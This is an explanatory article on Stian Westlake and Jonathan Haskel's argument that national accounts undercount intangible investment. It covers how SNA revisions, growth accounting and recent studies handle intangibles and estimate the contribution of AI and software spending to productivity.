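# Stian Westlake on measuring intangible and AI investment in national statistics

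## What does GDP count as investment, and what does Westlake say it misses?

Stian Westlake is a British writer on innovation policy. He and the economist Jonathan Haskel argue that firms in rich countries now invest much of their money in assets with no physical form, and that official statistics count only some of this investment. They make this case in *Capitalism without Capital* (2017) and *Restarting the Future* (2022). According to UKRI's profile page *Stian Westlake*, he has been a management consultant at McKinsey, head of policy and research at the innovation think tank Nesta, adviser to three UK science ministers and chief executive of the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians. In June 2023 he became Executive Chair of the Economic and Social Research Council, the public funder of British social science. Haskel is professor of economics at Imperial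 College London and has served on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee and the board of the UK Statistics Authority.

Westlake and Haskel's partnership grew out of a measurement problem. In a January 2022 interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on the transformative role of intangible assets*, Westlake recalled that while at Nesta he wanted to know how much innovation was happening in a company or a whole country. Adding up research budgets or technology spending did not answer the question. Haskel and others were already studying capital other than machines, buildings and vehicles, and that seemed to Westlake to fit what he wanted to measure.

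### Investment and running costs

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up each firm's value added, which is its output minus its intermediate consumption (the goods and services it uses up in production). Adding up sales would count the miller's flour twice, because its value is also included in the baker's sales. These calculations are part of the national accounts, the official system of statistics from which GDP, investment and productivity figures come.

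Statisticians do not subtract the price of an investment, such as an oven that bakes bread for ten years, from the baker's output, because the oven is not used up this year. In economic terms, spending is investment if it should "yield a return in a future period" (Corrado, 2025). In practice, the benefits must last longer than a year, as Josh Martin, formerly of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), explains in *Measuring the other half of investment*. Capitalising spending means recording it as investment that creates an asset. Intangible investment is spending with lasting benefits on things that are not physical, such as software, research, design, brands, training and better organisation.

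A firm might sell goods for 100 and buy inputs for 40, including 10 for consultants to redesign its operations. If statisticians treat the redesign as a running cost, they subtract all 40 and the firm's value added is 60. If they count it as investment, they subtract only 30 and value added is 70. GDP is therefore 10 higher, although the firm's customers, invoices and cash are the same.

That extra 10 is not double counting, even though the consultants' fee is already in GDP as their own output. Suppose the consultants and the other suppliers buy no inputs. Under the first treatment, the suppliers contribute 30, the consultants 10 and the firm 60, which adds up to 100, the value of the goods. Under the second, the total is 110 because the economy has produced two final products, goods worth 100 and a reorganisation that cost 10 and will keep benefiting the firm. GDP also rises by 10 if the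 firm's own staff do the redesign. Economists call that own-account investment, and it is harder to measure because there is no invoice.

### How the boundary has moved

Countries agree internationally on which spending counts as investment. The standard they follow in compiling their accounts is the System of National Accounts (SNA), and its asset boundary separates investment from other spending. The first worldwide edition dates from 1953 (van de Ven, 2022). Later revisions have widened the boundary to include spending that counted as running costs under the first edition.

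The 1993 revision added software, mineral exploration and artistic originals such as films and books to investment. The 2008 revision added research and development (R&D). Poquiz and Coyle (2026), in *When the economy gets bigger overnight*, estimate that adding R&D raised the level of GDP by 1.5 to 2 per cent, or about a year's growth. The effect was larger in the United States, at 2.5 per cent of 2012 GDP, compared with about 1.1 per cent of 1999 GDP for software, according to a review of *Capitalism without Capital* in *Public Sector Economics*. The figure of roughly 6 per cent sometimes cited for Britain is the combined effect of all the changes made to GDP in 2014, including the addition of prostitution and illegal drugs.

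Such revisions raise the level of GDP once. They change its growth rate only if the newly counted spending grows faster or slower than the rest of GDP, and Poquiz and Coyle say that R&D did not permanently outpace GDP after 2014. A one-off increase can still matter to a finance minister. Poquiz and Coyle say the larger GDP alone would have cut Britain's forecast debt ratio for 2015–16 by 3.8 percentage points, but the same round of changes also moved £135 billion of liabilities onto the public books.

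Data is the latest addition. The 2008 rules counted a database as an asset but not the information in it (Singh, 2025). The 2025 revision counts the information as well, and statisticians are to value it by adding up what it cost to produce. The UN Economic and Social Council (2025) recommended the revision as the international standard in June of that year. Poquiz and Coyle expect it to add between 1 and 2 per cent to the level of British GDP, based on experimental American and Canadian estimates (their article gives two slightly different ranges). The United States did not adopt the 2008 rules until 2013, and European countries did not until 2014. According to OECD's *Investment*, comparable figures on the 2025 basis are not expected for enough countries before about 2030.

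In December 2023 the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2023), the group of international agencies that steers revisions of the SNA, also proposed counting brands and other "marketing assets" as something firms produce. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Consolidated List of Recommendations*, the change would have raised GDP, because firms build most of these assets in-house and the accounts do not show them. The UN Statistical Commission rejected the proposal in March 2024, citing what IMF slides describe as conceptual and practical concerns. Countries may publish separate, extended accounts that include brands, but the core accounts keep the 2008 treatment. A brand that a company has built itself therefore appears in them only when somebody buys it, alone or with the company, and even then it does not count as something the economy produced.

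The table shows which intangibles on economists' usual list GDP counts as investment. Corrado adapts the list from earlier work with Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel. The table follows the UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026) for what the published British accounts cover.

| Type of spending | Position in the SNA |
|---|---|
| Software | Inside since 1993 |
| Mineral exploration | Inside since 1993 |
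| Artistic, entertainment and literary originals | Inside since 1993 |
| Databases | Inside, but without their information content until 2025 |
| Research and development | Inside since 2008 |
| Data | Inside since 2025; not yet in published UK figures |
| Industrial design | Outside |
| Development of financial products | Outside |
| Branding and market research | Outside; proposal rejected in 2024 |
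| Business processes and organisation | Outside |
| Training by employers | Outside |

GDP therefore does count some intangibles as investment, though people often take Westlake and Haskel to be saying that it ignores them. The investment figures include software, databases, R&D, mineral exploration and artistic originals. Spending excluded from investment, such as consultants' fees and trainers' wages, still shows up in the economy's output, but the accounts don't record that it created anything durable.

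The UK government's *Investment in Intangibles*, which uses the broad list, puts British intangible investment in 2014 at £133 billion and tangible investment at £121 billion. Official statistics counted software (£28 billion) and R&D (£19 billion) as investment, but not training (£26 billion), organisation (£22 billion), branding (£15 billion) or design (£14 billion), which together come to £77 billion. The remaining £9 billion covers artistic originals, which count, and new financial products, which do not. Official statistics therefore counted between 35 and 42 per cent of British intangible investment. The Productivity Institute (2023) also finds that the part already in the UK national accounts is relatively small.

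### The argument of *Capitalism without Capital*

Westlake's test for an asset is close to the official one. An asset must last, typically for more than a year, bring a lasting benefit to the business that makes it, and cost something up front to acquire or develop. He disagrees with the official view of which spending passes this test. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that money spent on building a durable supply chain or turning a firm into a high performer passes, just as R&D and a big software installation do. He also resists calling all this the "knowledge economy", because a brand or a well-run organisation depends on emotional and human ties as much as on knowledge.

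Haskel's favourite example in the same interview is Les Mills, the New Zealand company behind the exercise class Body Pump. It has a brand, software that sends the routines to gyms around the world, and the know-how to negotiate music rights, but it doesn't own the gyms or their equipment. Under the rules above, its software counts as investment, while its spending on the brand and business relationships counts as a running cost. A statistician reading its accounts would therefore see rather little investment.

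The book argues that whole economies have made the same shift. Westlake told City Journal that business investment used to be mainly in physical things, but that "the majority of business investment" in countries like the US and UK is now intangible. The shift took roughly half a century, according to Imperial College London's report on the book's launch, *We need to change the way we look at the economy*.

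How far the figures support this depends on which intangibles are counted. On the broad list, intangibles made up 52 per cent of British business investment in 2014. Counting only those in the national accounts lowers their share to between 28 and 32 per cent. Martin likewise notes that ONS estimates show a roughly even split between tangible and intangible investment only when they include intangibles left out of the national accounts. He adds that the split had been roughly even for two decades, so most of the shift, at least in Britain, seems to have happened before the turn of the century. The Productivity Institute found that since the financial crisis, tangible investment has fallen substantially as a share of value added in the UK, the US and two groups of EU countries, while the intangible share has risen only slightly. Westlake told City Journal that the long growth of intangible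 investment began to slow at about the time of the crisis.

A gap in the statistics can make a change in the type of investment look like a fall in the amount. The Star Tribune's review of *Capitalism without Capital* notes that rich countries' low rate of business investment is one of the puzzles the book sets out to explain. In the 2014 British figures, the official boundary leaves out roughly a third of all the investment on the broad list.

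The gap also varies by sector. Haskel (2024) points out in *The intangible aspects of R&D* that much R&D takes place in manufacturing, while service firms invest heavily in other intangibles. Accounts that capitalise a drug company's laboratory work but not a retailer's staff training will therefore measure investment by manufacturers better than investment by service firms, even in economies made up mostly of services. Jonathan Athow, then a senior official at the ONS, also warned in Imperial College London's *Intangible assets are key to modern economic activity* that leaving out some intangibles could reduce understanding of the economy as it becomes more service-based.

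Westlake and Haskel argue that the missing investment matters more because intangible assets, such as brands, differ from physical ones, such as blast furnaces, in four ways. Westlake calls these the four S's.

Intangibles are *scalable*. A firm can use one piece of software across a business of any size, whereas the owner of a factory that reaches capacity must build another. They are also *sunk*, because the money spent on them is hard to recover. A bank can sell a bankrupt firm's building, but the firm's half-finished software may be worth nothing to anyone else, which is one reason banks are reluctant to lend against such assets. Intangibles have *spillovers*, because other firms can copy ideas they did not pay for. Haskel cites an Indian film called *Hari Puttar*, whose title drew a challenge from the owners of the Harry Potter rights. Intangibles also have *synergies*, as with the iPhone,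 whose design, operating system and App Store are worth far more together than apart.

Westlake and Haskel use these properties to explain why the best firms have pulled away from the rest. A company that already has several good intangibles gains more from the next one and can use it across a larger business. Westlake believes laggards respond by investing less, so firms like Google and Facebook can invest very heavily while total investment in the economy stays low.

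### Why spillovers show up as productivity

Spillovers have a particular place in the statistics, and Westlake builds an argument on it. Growth accounting is a method that divides the growth of output into contributions from labour, from capital and from a remainder, called total factor productivity (TFP):

growth of output = (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + growth of TFP

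Economists measure everything in this equation except the last term, TFP growth, which they get by subtraction. Say labour earns 60 per cent of income and capital 40 per cent, and labour grows by 1 per cent and capital by 2 per cent. Labour and capital then account for 1.4 points of growth (0.6 plus 0.8). If output grows by 2 per cent, TFP growth is the remaining 0.6 points.

If one firm develops a better design and its rivals copy it for free, raising output growth to 2.1 per cent, the extra 0.1 percentage points are counted in TFP, which rises to 0.7. The rivals have hired nobody and bought no equipment. The method measures capital's contribution by what it earns for its owner, and the design's owner earns nothing from the copies.

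If firms invest less in intangibles, others have less to copy, so TFP growth in particular should weaken. Westlake therefore treats the slowdown in TFP growth after the financial crisis, in the US, the UK and other countries, as evidence that firms were investing less in intangibles. He told City Journal that it was "the smoking gun". The evidence fits his account, but that phrase is too strong because TFP is a remainder, which also includes measurement errors and every other cause of slower innovation. Some of the effect of the uncounted investment ends up in TFP too. If the consultants' redesign raises the firm's output next year, the accounts show more output with no extra capital to explain it. Separating these effects requires an estimate of how much firms spend on the assets outside the boundary.

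## How are the missing investments estimated, and do they change the growth record?

Most estimates of the missing investment follow a method that American economists developed in the mid-2000s. In *Intangible Capital and Economic Growth*, Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2006) define investment broadly, as any use of resources that lowers consumption now in order to raise it later. By that definition, a firm invests when it trains its drivers, just as it does when it buys vans. But in-house training, unlike a van, has no price or resale market, so much of the method consists of ways to estimate missing numbers.

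### From spending to a stock of capital

Corrado and colleagues sort intangibles into three classes. *Computerised information* is mostly software. *Innovative property* is scientific R&D plus other creative work, such as making films and developing financial products. *Economic competencies* are brands, employees' skills and the way a firm organises itself. In the United States in the late 1990s, investment in economic competencies nearly equalled investment in the other two classes combined.

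Researchers first estimated what firms spent on each type of asset. Official series covered software and scientific R&D. For the rest, they used the closest available data, such as the revenues of management consultancies and surveys of employers about training. They then decided how much of the spending had effects that lasted more than a year. They counted 60 per cent of advertising spending as investment and the rest as a running cost, based on studies of how quickly advertisements lose their effect.

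Economists estimate own-account investment, which firms produce for their own use, from the wages of the staff who produce it. If a firm employs 20 designers at £50,000 each, and they spend half their time on designs it will use for years, the investment is £500,000. The share of time is harder to find out than the pay. For managers' work on improving the firm, Corrado and colleagues relied partly on the number and cost of executives, and concede that such flows are "imprecisely estimated".

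The next step is to choose a deflator, a price index used to remove the effect of price changes from spending. If spending on training rises by 5 per cent and its price by 2 per cent, firms are buying about 3 per cent more training. But nobody publishes a price for reorganisation. Earlier studies of R&D had relied partly on wages, but using wages alone means assuming that researchers never become more productive. Corrado and colleagues instead used the general price of business output, which they called a placeholder.

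They then add up the years of investment, allowing for what wears out or goes out of date:

K(t) = (1 − d)K(t−1) + I(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of an asset in year t, I(t) is that year's investment after adjusting for prices, and d is the depreciation rate, the fraction of the stock's value lost each year. A stock of 100 that depreciates at 20 per cent and receives 30 of new investment becomes 110. The table gives the rates they assumed and the stock that steady investment of £100 million a year would eventually sustain at each rate, which is £100 million divided by d.

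| Asset | Depreciation per year | Stock sustained by £100m a year |
|---|---|---|
| R&D, scientific and other | 20% | £500m |
| Computerised information | 33% | £303m |
| Training and organisation | 40% | £250m |
| Brands | 60% | £167m |

The evidence for these rates is weak. Published estimates for R&D ran from 11 to 26 per cent, so investing £100 million a year could sustain a stock of £909 million at the lowest rate but only £385 million at the highest. Some studies of advertising found no lasting effect, while one found effects lasting up to seven years. The 40 per cent rate for training and organisation is simply the average of the rates for brands and R&D.

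For growth accounting, economists also need to know each stock's share of income. Corrado and colleagues assume that firms invest until every asset, tangible or not, earns the same net return. The yearly cost of using an asset is then that return plus depreciation, minus any rise in the asset's price.

Their results support the suspicion that TFP growth had included the effects of uncounted capital. Counting intangibles cut American TFP growth in 1995–2003 to 1.08 per cent a year, from 1.42 per cent in accounts that leave out all intangibles, including software. It also lowered labour's share of income from about 70 to 60 per cent, because the extra output is counted as income for the owners of capital.

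### The Innovation Index and the ONS

In 2008 the British government asked Nesta to design an index of innovation that went beyond R&D. Westlake was responsible for the project and signed the foreword to one of its component reports, NESTA's *The wider conditions for innovation in the UK* (2009). The pilot, Nesta's *Innovation Index 2009* (2009), applied the American method to Britain with better data on design, which included the hours employees spent on design in-house. It estimated private-sector investment in innovation at £133 billion in 2007, of which only 11 per cent was R&D.

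Haskel, Peter Goodridge and Gavin Wallis produced the third release's estimates in *UK Innovation Index*. They drew on a new survey in which Nesta and the ONS asked firms directly about their intangible spending. In 2009, British firms invested £124.2 billion in intangibles and £92.7 billion in tangible assets. Bravo-Biosca and MacAulay report in *Innovation Index 2012* that 70 per cent of the intangible total was own-account. Most of that total therefore rests on estimates of how staff spent their time.

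The Index's best-known claim is less secure than its investment figures. Nesta's pilot attributed two-thirds of private-sector productivity growth between 2000 and 2007 to innovation. Bravo-Biosca and MacAulay explain that the Index counts both the contribution of intangible capital and all TFP growth as innovation. Between 1990 and 2005 intangible capital accounted for a fifth of productivity growth and TFP for two-fifths, so most of the measured innovation was the unexplained remainder. TFP growth then turned negative in 2005–09. Idle staff and equipment also lower TFP, so the recession is a likelier reason for the fall than a loss of know-how in British firms.

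The ONS kept publishing estimates for the broad list of intangibles, but as a supplement. In *Getting in touch with intangible assets* (2018), Rachel O'Brien, its head of intangible and infrastructure assets, wrote that the intangibles in the national accounts came to just under £46 billion for 2015, and that adding the others raised the total to just over £134 billion. She wrote that the accounts leave out assets such as brands and training because their benefits are thought to be used up too quickly, or because their value is hard to estimate. The ONS had no plans to add them to its headline investment figures, she added, because Britain's figures would then no longer match those of other countries.

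Corrado and colleagues had already answered the point about difficulty by arguing that whether something is an asset depends on how a firm uses it over time, not on how easily a statistician can value it. That is right as a definition, but it doesn't resolve the ONS's concern about comparability, which is a good reason for one country not to change its headline figures alone. A headline number based largely on assumed time shares would also be easy to dispute.

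### How large the investment is now

The fullest current estimates come from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and Luiss Business School in Rome. They also use the method of Corrado, Hulten and Sichel. WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026) puts intangible investment across 29 economies at 12.8 per cent of GDP in 2025 and tangible investment at 11.8 per cent. Official statistics do not count about 62 per cent of the intangible spending as investment.

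| Economy | Year | Intangible, % of GDP | Tangible, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2025 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| France | 2025 | 15.2 | 11.1 |
| United Kingdom | 2025 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Japan | 2024 | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| India (intangibles: formal sector) | 2023 | 10.0 | 19.3 |

Westlake's claim that most business investment is now intangible therefore holds for Britain and the United States on the broad list, but not for every rich country. Japan and Italy still invest more in tangible assets.

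Brands make up a large share of the British figure and are the most contestable item in it. If one cola maker's campaign wins customers from another, the first firm has gained an asset that will earn money for years, but the economy may have gained nothing because the second firm has lost as much. WIPO describes brand investment as a way for firms to capture value and move into better-paid work, "rather than as a driver of aggregate growth". However, a trusted name does provide a real service by saving buyers the trouble of checking quality. Brand investment was 3 per cent of British GDP in 2025, compared with 1.8 per cent in the United States. Without it, British intangible investment would be about 10.5 per cent of GDP, still slightly above tangible investment.

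### When undercounting changes growth

Leaving investment out of GDP makes its level too low, but even a large omission distorts growth only if the missing investment grows at a different rate from published GDP. Suppose published GDP rises by 2 per cent, from 100 to 102. If uncounted investment rises from 10 to 12, the full total goes from 110 to 114 and true growth is 3.6 per cent. If uncounted investment stays at 10, the total goes from 110 to 112 and true growth is only 1.8 per cent. If uncounted investment also grows by 2 per cent, published growth is correct.

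Haskel is among the authors of a 2024 article that gives the general rule. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, in *Intangible Capital, TFP Growth and Green Shoots in New Productivity Data*, write it as:

true growth − published growth = s × (growth of uncounted investment − published growth)

Here s is uncounted investment as a share of the enlarged GDP. In the first case above, s is 10/110, or 9.1 per cent. Multiplying this by the 18-point gap in growth rates gives the missing 1.6 points.

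Gaps like that are rare in real economies. Bontadini and colleagues find that counting all the intangibles raised measured output per hour in 2019 by 11.5 per cent in the UK and 10.7 per cent in the US. The effect on growth was much smaller, generally a few tenths of a percentage point a year at most. In the US, the effect was larger after the financial crisis than before, which made the productivity slowdown look about 0.2 percentage points milder. In the UK, it was similar in both periods, so the slowdown looked about the same.

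The American result also depends on the deflator. Bontadini and colleagues replaced the old placeholder with prices for specific services, including advertising media, whose price has fallen steeply since 2009. When an asset gets cheaper, the same spending buys more of it, so real investment grows faster. Some of the extra growth therefore depends on the assumption that a pound of online advertising now builds much more brand than it did in 2009.

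### The productivity J-curve

Timing can matter more when a new technology arrives. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) study technologies used across the whole economy, such as electricity and computing. Firms that adopt one must redesign their processes and retrain their staff before they benefit from it, and the national accounts mostly leave out that work.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers produce goods worth 100. One year, five of them stop making goods and reorganise production around new computers. Published output falls to 95 with the same workforce, so measured TFP drops by 5 per cent, although the economy has also produced a reorganisation worth 5. The next year all 100 go back to making goods, and the better organisation raises output to 103. Measured TFP rises by more than 8 per cent. In full accounts, TFP would not change in either year,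 because the reorganisation would count as output in the first year and the extra 3 would count as the return on that asset in the second. Plotted over time, the error in measured TFP growth dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

The growth-accounting formula of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, slightly rearranged, is:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (1 − h) × u × growth of the hidden stock − h × (growth of hidden investment − measured TFP growth)

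h is hidden investment as a share of full output, and u is the income earned by the hidden stock as a share of measured output. Early on, firms are investing fast and have little hidden stock, so the part after the minus sign is larger and measured growth is too low. Later, new investment has levelled off and the large hidden stock raises ordinary output, so measured growth is too high because the accounts count what the hidden capital produced as TFP.

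Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the missing investment from share prices instead of spending data. They counted any excess of a firm's market value over the value of its recorded assets as intangible capital. They lacked the firm-level data to estimate that excess for computer hardware and software, so they assumed, based on earlier studies, that each dollar of recorded capital corresponded to ten dollars of market value. On that assumption, the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official measure.

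That figure describes the computer and software era, and it depends on the ten-to-one ratio, since smaller ratios give much smaller corrections. Share prices also reflect market power and investors' moods, which are not assets that firms have built.

Including the estimated missing investment makes the slowdown in TFP growth larger, because it raises growth more in 1995–2004 than in 2005–2017. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63 per cent a year in the first period to 0.40 per cent in the second, a drop of 1.23 percentage points. Corrected growth fell from 2.20 to 0.71 per cent, a drop of 1.49 points.

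### The slowdown after the financial crisis

*Restarting the Future* reports that intangible investment slowed. According to the economics column *Free exchange*, Westlake and Haskel note that the stock of intangible capital in rich countries typically grew by 3 to 7 per cent a year between 1995 and 2008. In the following decade, growth barely exceeded 3 per cent in any year. Investment also stopped rising as a share of GDP, even though company profits were strong.

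The book reports slower growth in intangible investment since the crisis, though some accounts, including The European's *Fixing our intangible economy*, describe this as a decline. WIPO's newer figures show real intangible investment growing by 3.5 per cent a year between 2008 and 2025. In the 22 EU countries, the UK and the US, it grew by 5.5 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025, though the pandemic made 2020 a low starting point.

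If the book is right, undercounting cannot be the main cause of weak growth. By the rule above, published figures exaggerate a slowdown only if uncounted investment held up better than the rest of GDP. If it slowed at least as sharply, the true slowdown was at least as bad as the published one. In other work that points the same way, Haskel, Goodridge and Wallis examined the mismeasurement of output in Britain and concluded that the productivity puzzle was a TFP puzzle.

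Westlake and Haskel blame institutions for slow growth. Haskel writes that economies are partway through a shift from tangible to intangible investment, and that the institutions they depend on, especially financial ones, have failed to keep up. Banks, for example, are reluctant to lend against intangibles. When the two appeared on the podcast Productivity Puzzles in 2022, the host introduced their book as a new explanation of slow growth and a case for resetting institutions and policies.

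The 2024 estimates by Haskel and his co-authors complicate this account. The table shows how many percentage points intangible capital and TFP each added to annual growth in market-sector output per hour. The first period starts in 1998 for the UK.

| Economy | Intangibles, 1996–2007 | Intangibles, 2008–2019 | TFP, 1996–2007 | TFP, 2008–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
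| United Kingdom | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.21 | −0.22 |
| Nine EU countries | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.28 | −0.35 |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

The figures for Britain and Japan match the book's account, but in the United States and the EU countries the contribution of intangibles held steady while TFP growth collapsed. Part of the conflict may arise because the book tracks the growth of the whole stock, while these figures depend on capital per hour worked, and hours also grew more slowly after 2007. The new deflators probably explain some of the rest.

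Bontadini and colleagues also think the usual comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because it starts from the boom years after 1995. With a longer baseline and a correction for the falling prices of consumers' phone and internet services, the drop in TFP growth roughly halves, to 0.71 percentage points in the UK and 0.38 in the US. The price correction is unrelated to missing investment.

To explain what remains, Bontadini and colleagues suspect that ideas now spread less easily between firms. Earlier research implied that each 1 per cent of growth in intangible capital led to about 0.2 per cent of TFP growth through copying. If that effect has halved, it would have reduced TFP growth by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year. The halving is an assumption, and they call their results preliminary. Their explanation differs from Westlake's, which is that firms were investing less and so left less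 to copy. In the United States, firms kept investing but seem to have copied less from one another. One possible reason, they suggest, is that AI tools depend on data that companies keep to themselves.

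## How does AI spending enter the statistics, and how much growth has been traced to it?

Westlake does not appear to have published a method for measuring AI or an estimate of how much it adds to growth. Haskel has published such work with Filippo Bontadini, Carol Corrado and Cecilia Jona-Lasinio, applying the framework he shares with Westlake.

Published national accounts have no separate entry for AI. The 2025 SNA makes AI a distinct type of software (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025, *Making AI Count*), but countries have not yet implemented it. Until they do, AI spending is spread across software, computer equipment, research and bought-in services. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, acknowledge in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that little is known about the production of AI.

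### One firm's AI spending

Suppose a British insurer spends £10 million on AI in a year.

| Spending | £ million | Treatment in the national accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 3 | Investment in equipment |
| Claims software written by its own staff | 2 | Own-account investment |
| Pay-as-you-go access to an AI model | 2 | Intermediate consumption |
| Staff time spent building up data | 1 | Investment under the 2025 SNA, but not yet in published UK figures |
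| Retraining by outside firms | 2 | Intermediate consumption |

Published figures would show investment of £5 million, or £6 million once Britain adopts the new rules. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that accounting rules treat most of firms' spending on building models, datasets and the routines around them as a running cost. That is right about the routines and retraining, but too strong about models that firms build themselves and, under the new rules, about data.

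The servers raise investment by £3 million, but if they come from abroad they do not raise GDP. Measured by spending, GDP is:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Because the servers were made abroad, they add £3 million to both investment and imports, which cancel out in GDP. Installing them adds to GDP if British electricians do the work, and the servers contribute in later years through what the insurer produces with them. A country that imports its chips can therefore have a large investment boom and a much smaller rise in GDP. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft from April 2026 by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, estimates that AI chips brought in about $180 billion worldwide in 2025, compared with $72 billion for AI software and services.

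The model bill is harder to classify. Suppose the insurer's staff use £1.5 million of it to process this year's claims and £0.5 million to adapt a model that the firm will use for years. Under the existing rules, the £0.5 million belongs in own-account investment because it is part of the cost of making an asset. But both uses appear on the same invoice, so statisticians would have to find out how the firm divided the spending.

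Whether AI spending counts as investment also depends on the contract. Under the 2025 SNA, a software licence of a year or more is an asset of the firm that holds it, even if the software runs on a cloud provider's computers. A long contract for dedicated cloud hardware can also count as the user's investment, if the user bears the risk of operating it. Payments per query do not count as investment. Two insurers could therefore use the same model for the same work and report different amounts of investment.

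### Counted at the provider, or counted nowhere

The £1.5 million the insurer pays for processing claims is in effect rent on the provider's capital. The accounts already include what the provider spent on buying servers and training the model as the provider's investment, so adding the insurer's payment to investment would count the same capital twice.

Bontadini and colleagues describe two errors in where AI earnings are recorded. Firms that use AI seem to earn less from AI capital than they do, and the firms that supply it seem to earn more. These errors roughly offset each other in totals for the economy, but they make AI look more concentrated in the technology industry than it is. Britain's domestic figures may not include the capital at all. If a British firm uses AI from an American provider whose machines are in Virginia, the investment appears in the American accounts and Britain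 records an imported service.

No one records the retraining or the £0.5 million of model access as investment, and the £1 million of data will also go unrecorded until the new rules take effect. Of the insurer's £10 million, £1.5 million pays for capital counted at the provider and £3.5 million is investment that is not counted anywhere.

Statisticians cannot yet make this split for real firms. Coyle and Poquiz note that statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy. In the two British surveys they compare, about 20 per cent of firms were using or testing AI in 2023 and 2024, but such surveys rarely measure how much firms spend on it. Brookings proposes that AI companies report how much text their models process for customers in each industry. This would be quick and would show how heavily firms use AI, but not how much it is worth to them.

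Coyle and Poquiz also doubt that valuing assets at cost will work for what AI produces. An advertising film that a firm uses for five years is an asset, but if a model makes it for almost nothing, its recorded value is almost nothing. Similarly, a dataset becomes more valuable when better models can learn from it, even though the cost of collecting it has not changed. Much AI use is also free. In May 2025 ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so household spending figures missed what the great majority of users received.

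### Two measures of AI's spread

In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini and colleagues treat AI as a bundle of software, data and computing power. They propose tracking its spread by the share of income that goes to the owners of AI capital and by how fast the rental price of that capital, the cost of using it for a period, is changing. A steep fall in that price suggests that productivity is growing faster in the firms making AI than elsewhere, and gives other firms a reason to use more AI.

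They name three things that distort these measures. Cloud services cause capital income to be recorded in the wrong industry, as described above. Official price indices miss much of the improvement in quality. And a few companies do most of the investing, so national averages may describe those companies and not the rest of the economy.

Another weakness of the income share is that it can fall even as AI use spreads. When the rental price of AI halves, its share of income rises if firms use three times as much AI, but falls if they use only one and a half times as much. The result depends on how easily firms can replace other inputs, such as labour, with AI. Using data from nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, Bontadini and colleagues find that older computer equipment and software were poor substitutes for labour. When they simulate a 10 per cent annual fall in the price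 of this equipment and software, its share of income drops to zero within 30 years and labour's share rises. A low share for AI could therefore mean that few firms use it or that it has become very cheap. The estimates also predate generative AI, which may replace labour more easily than older software did.

In American data, the income share of digital capital rose sharply from 2017, mostly within the industries that produce software. It rose only modestly in other industries, though it looks appreciably higher when Bontadini and colleagues include those industries' payments for cloud services. They could not separate AI from ordinary computing in those payments.

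They collected prices for 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long. Averaging the input and output prices, a million tokens from a leading model cost $45 when GPT-4 came out and $21 three years later. The fitted trend is a fall of 24.5 per cent a year, but prices varied so much that the data are also consistent with no fall. To allow for quality, they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The adjusted price fell by 38.5 per cent a year, with a range of 14 to 56 per cent.

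The adjusted figure assumes that a model with a 10 per cent higher score delivers 10 per cent more, which is hard to defend precisely. Test scores have no natural unit, and a small rise may make a model usable for work it could not do before. Bontadini and colleagues also gave unusually expensive releases a quarter of the normal weight and left out two models, including DeepSeek's very cheap R1. They call the index a proof of concept, and no official price index yet does the same job.

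### Software and American productivity

The same four economists had already looked for AI's effect in the growth figures. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that AI is useful in almost every industry and also speeds up the creation of new knowledge. Electricity had only the first of these properties, and hybrid corn, a better way to breed corn, had only the second. Haskel stressed AI's general usefulness in earlier talks, but he explains in *Our AI work* (2026) that he now thinks AI has both properties.

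Their model divides the economy in two. An upstream sector produces knowledge that firms can use for years, such as software, research and designs. A downstream sector uses that knowledge to produce everything else. The split runs through firms as well as between them, so a carmaker's research laboratory is upstream and its assembly line downstream. A technology can then raise growth in output per hour in two ways:

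production effect = upstream sector's share of output × its TFP growth

use effect = share of income earned by the new capital × growth of that capital per hour worked

How much a technology adds to growth depends partly on the share of national income its capital earns. Steam engines improved quickly after the 1760s, but until 1800 steam capital earned only 0.1 per cent of national income, and steam added about 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Software capital starts with a much larger share of income than steam did.

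For the United States, Bontadini and colleagues combined official productivity data with surveys of business research. They counted both software and research on software, including software inside other products, such as the code that controls a robot. Software industries produced about 6 per cent of business output in 2017–2024 and their total factor productivity grew by 5.6 per cent a year, which added 0.37 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour (the production effect). Software capital accounted for 6.9 per cent of income and grew by nearly 10 per cent a year per hour worked, which added 0.67 points (the use effect). Together, the two effects made up about half of the 2 per cent annual growth in output per hour.

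Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) wrote in the abstract of a shorter version, published under the same title, that AI was already materially affecting American productivity figures. The longer draft is more cautious, saying that linking the faster growth to advances in AI would take further research and that the result holds if one treats software as a reflection of AI.

That assumption is doubtful, because software includes payroll systems, databases and video games. The industries in the production effect also include newspaper publishers, because the official data do not separate them. The economists later estimated that 83 per cent of the world's software revenue in 2025 came from software with no generative AI features, though some of it used older machine learning. Software also already accounted for half of productivity growth in 2012–2017, contributing 0.4 points of the 0.8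 per cent annual growth in output per hour. Its contribution more than doubled after 2017, but so did productivity growth, so its share stayed the same. The results are good evidence that software matters a great deal to American growth, but they do not show how much of its contribution is due to AI.

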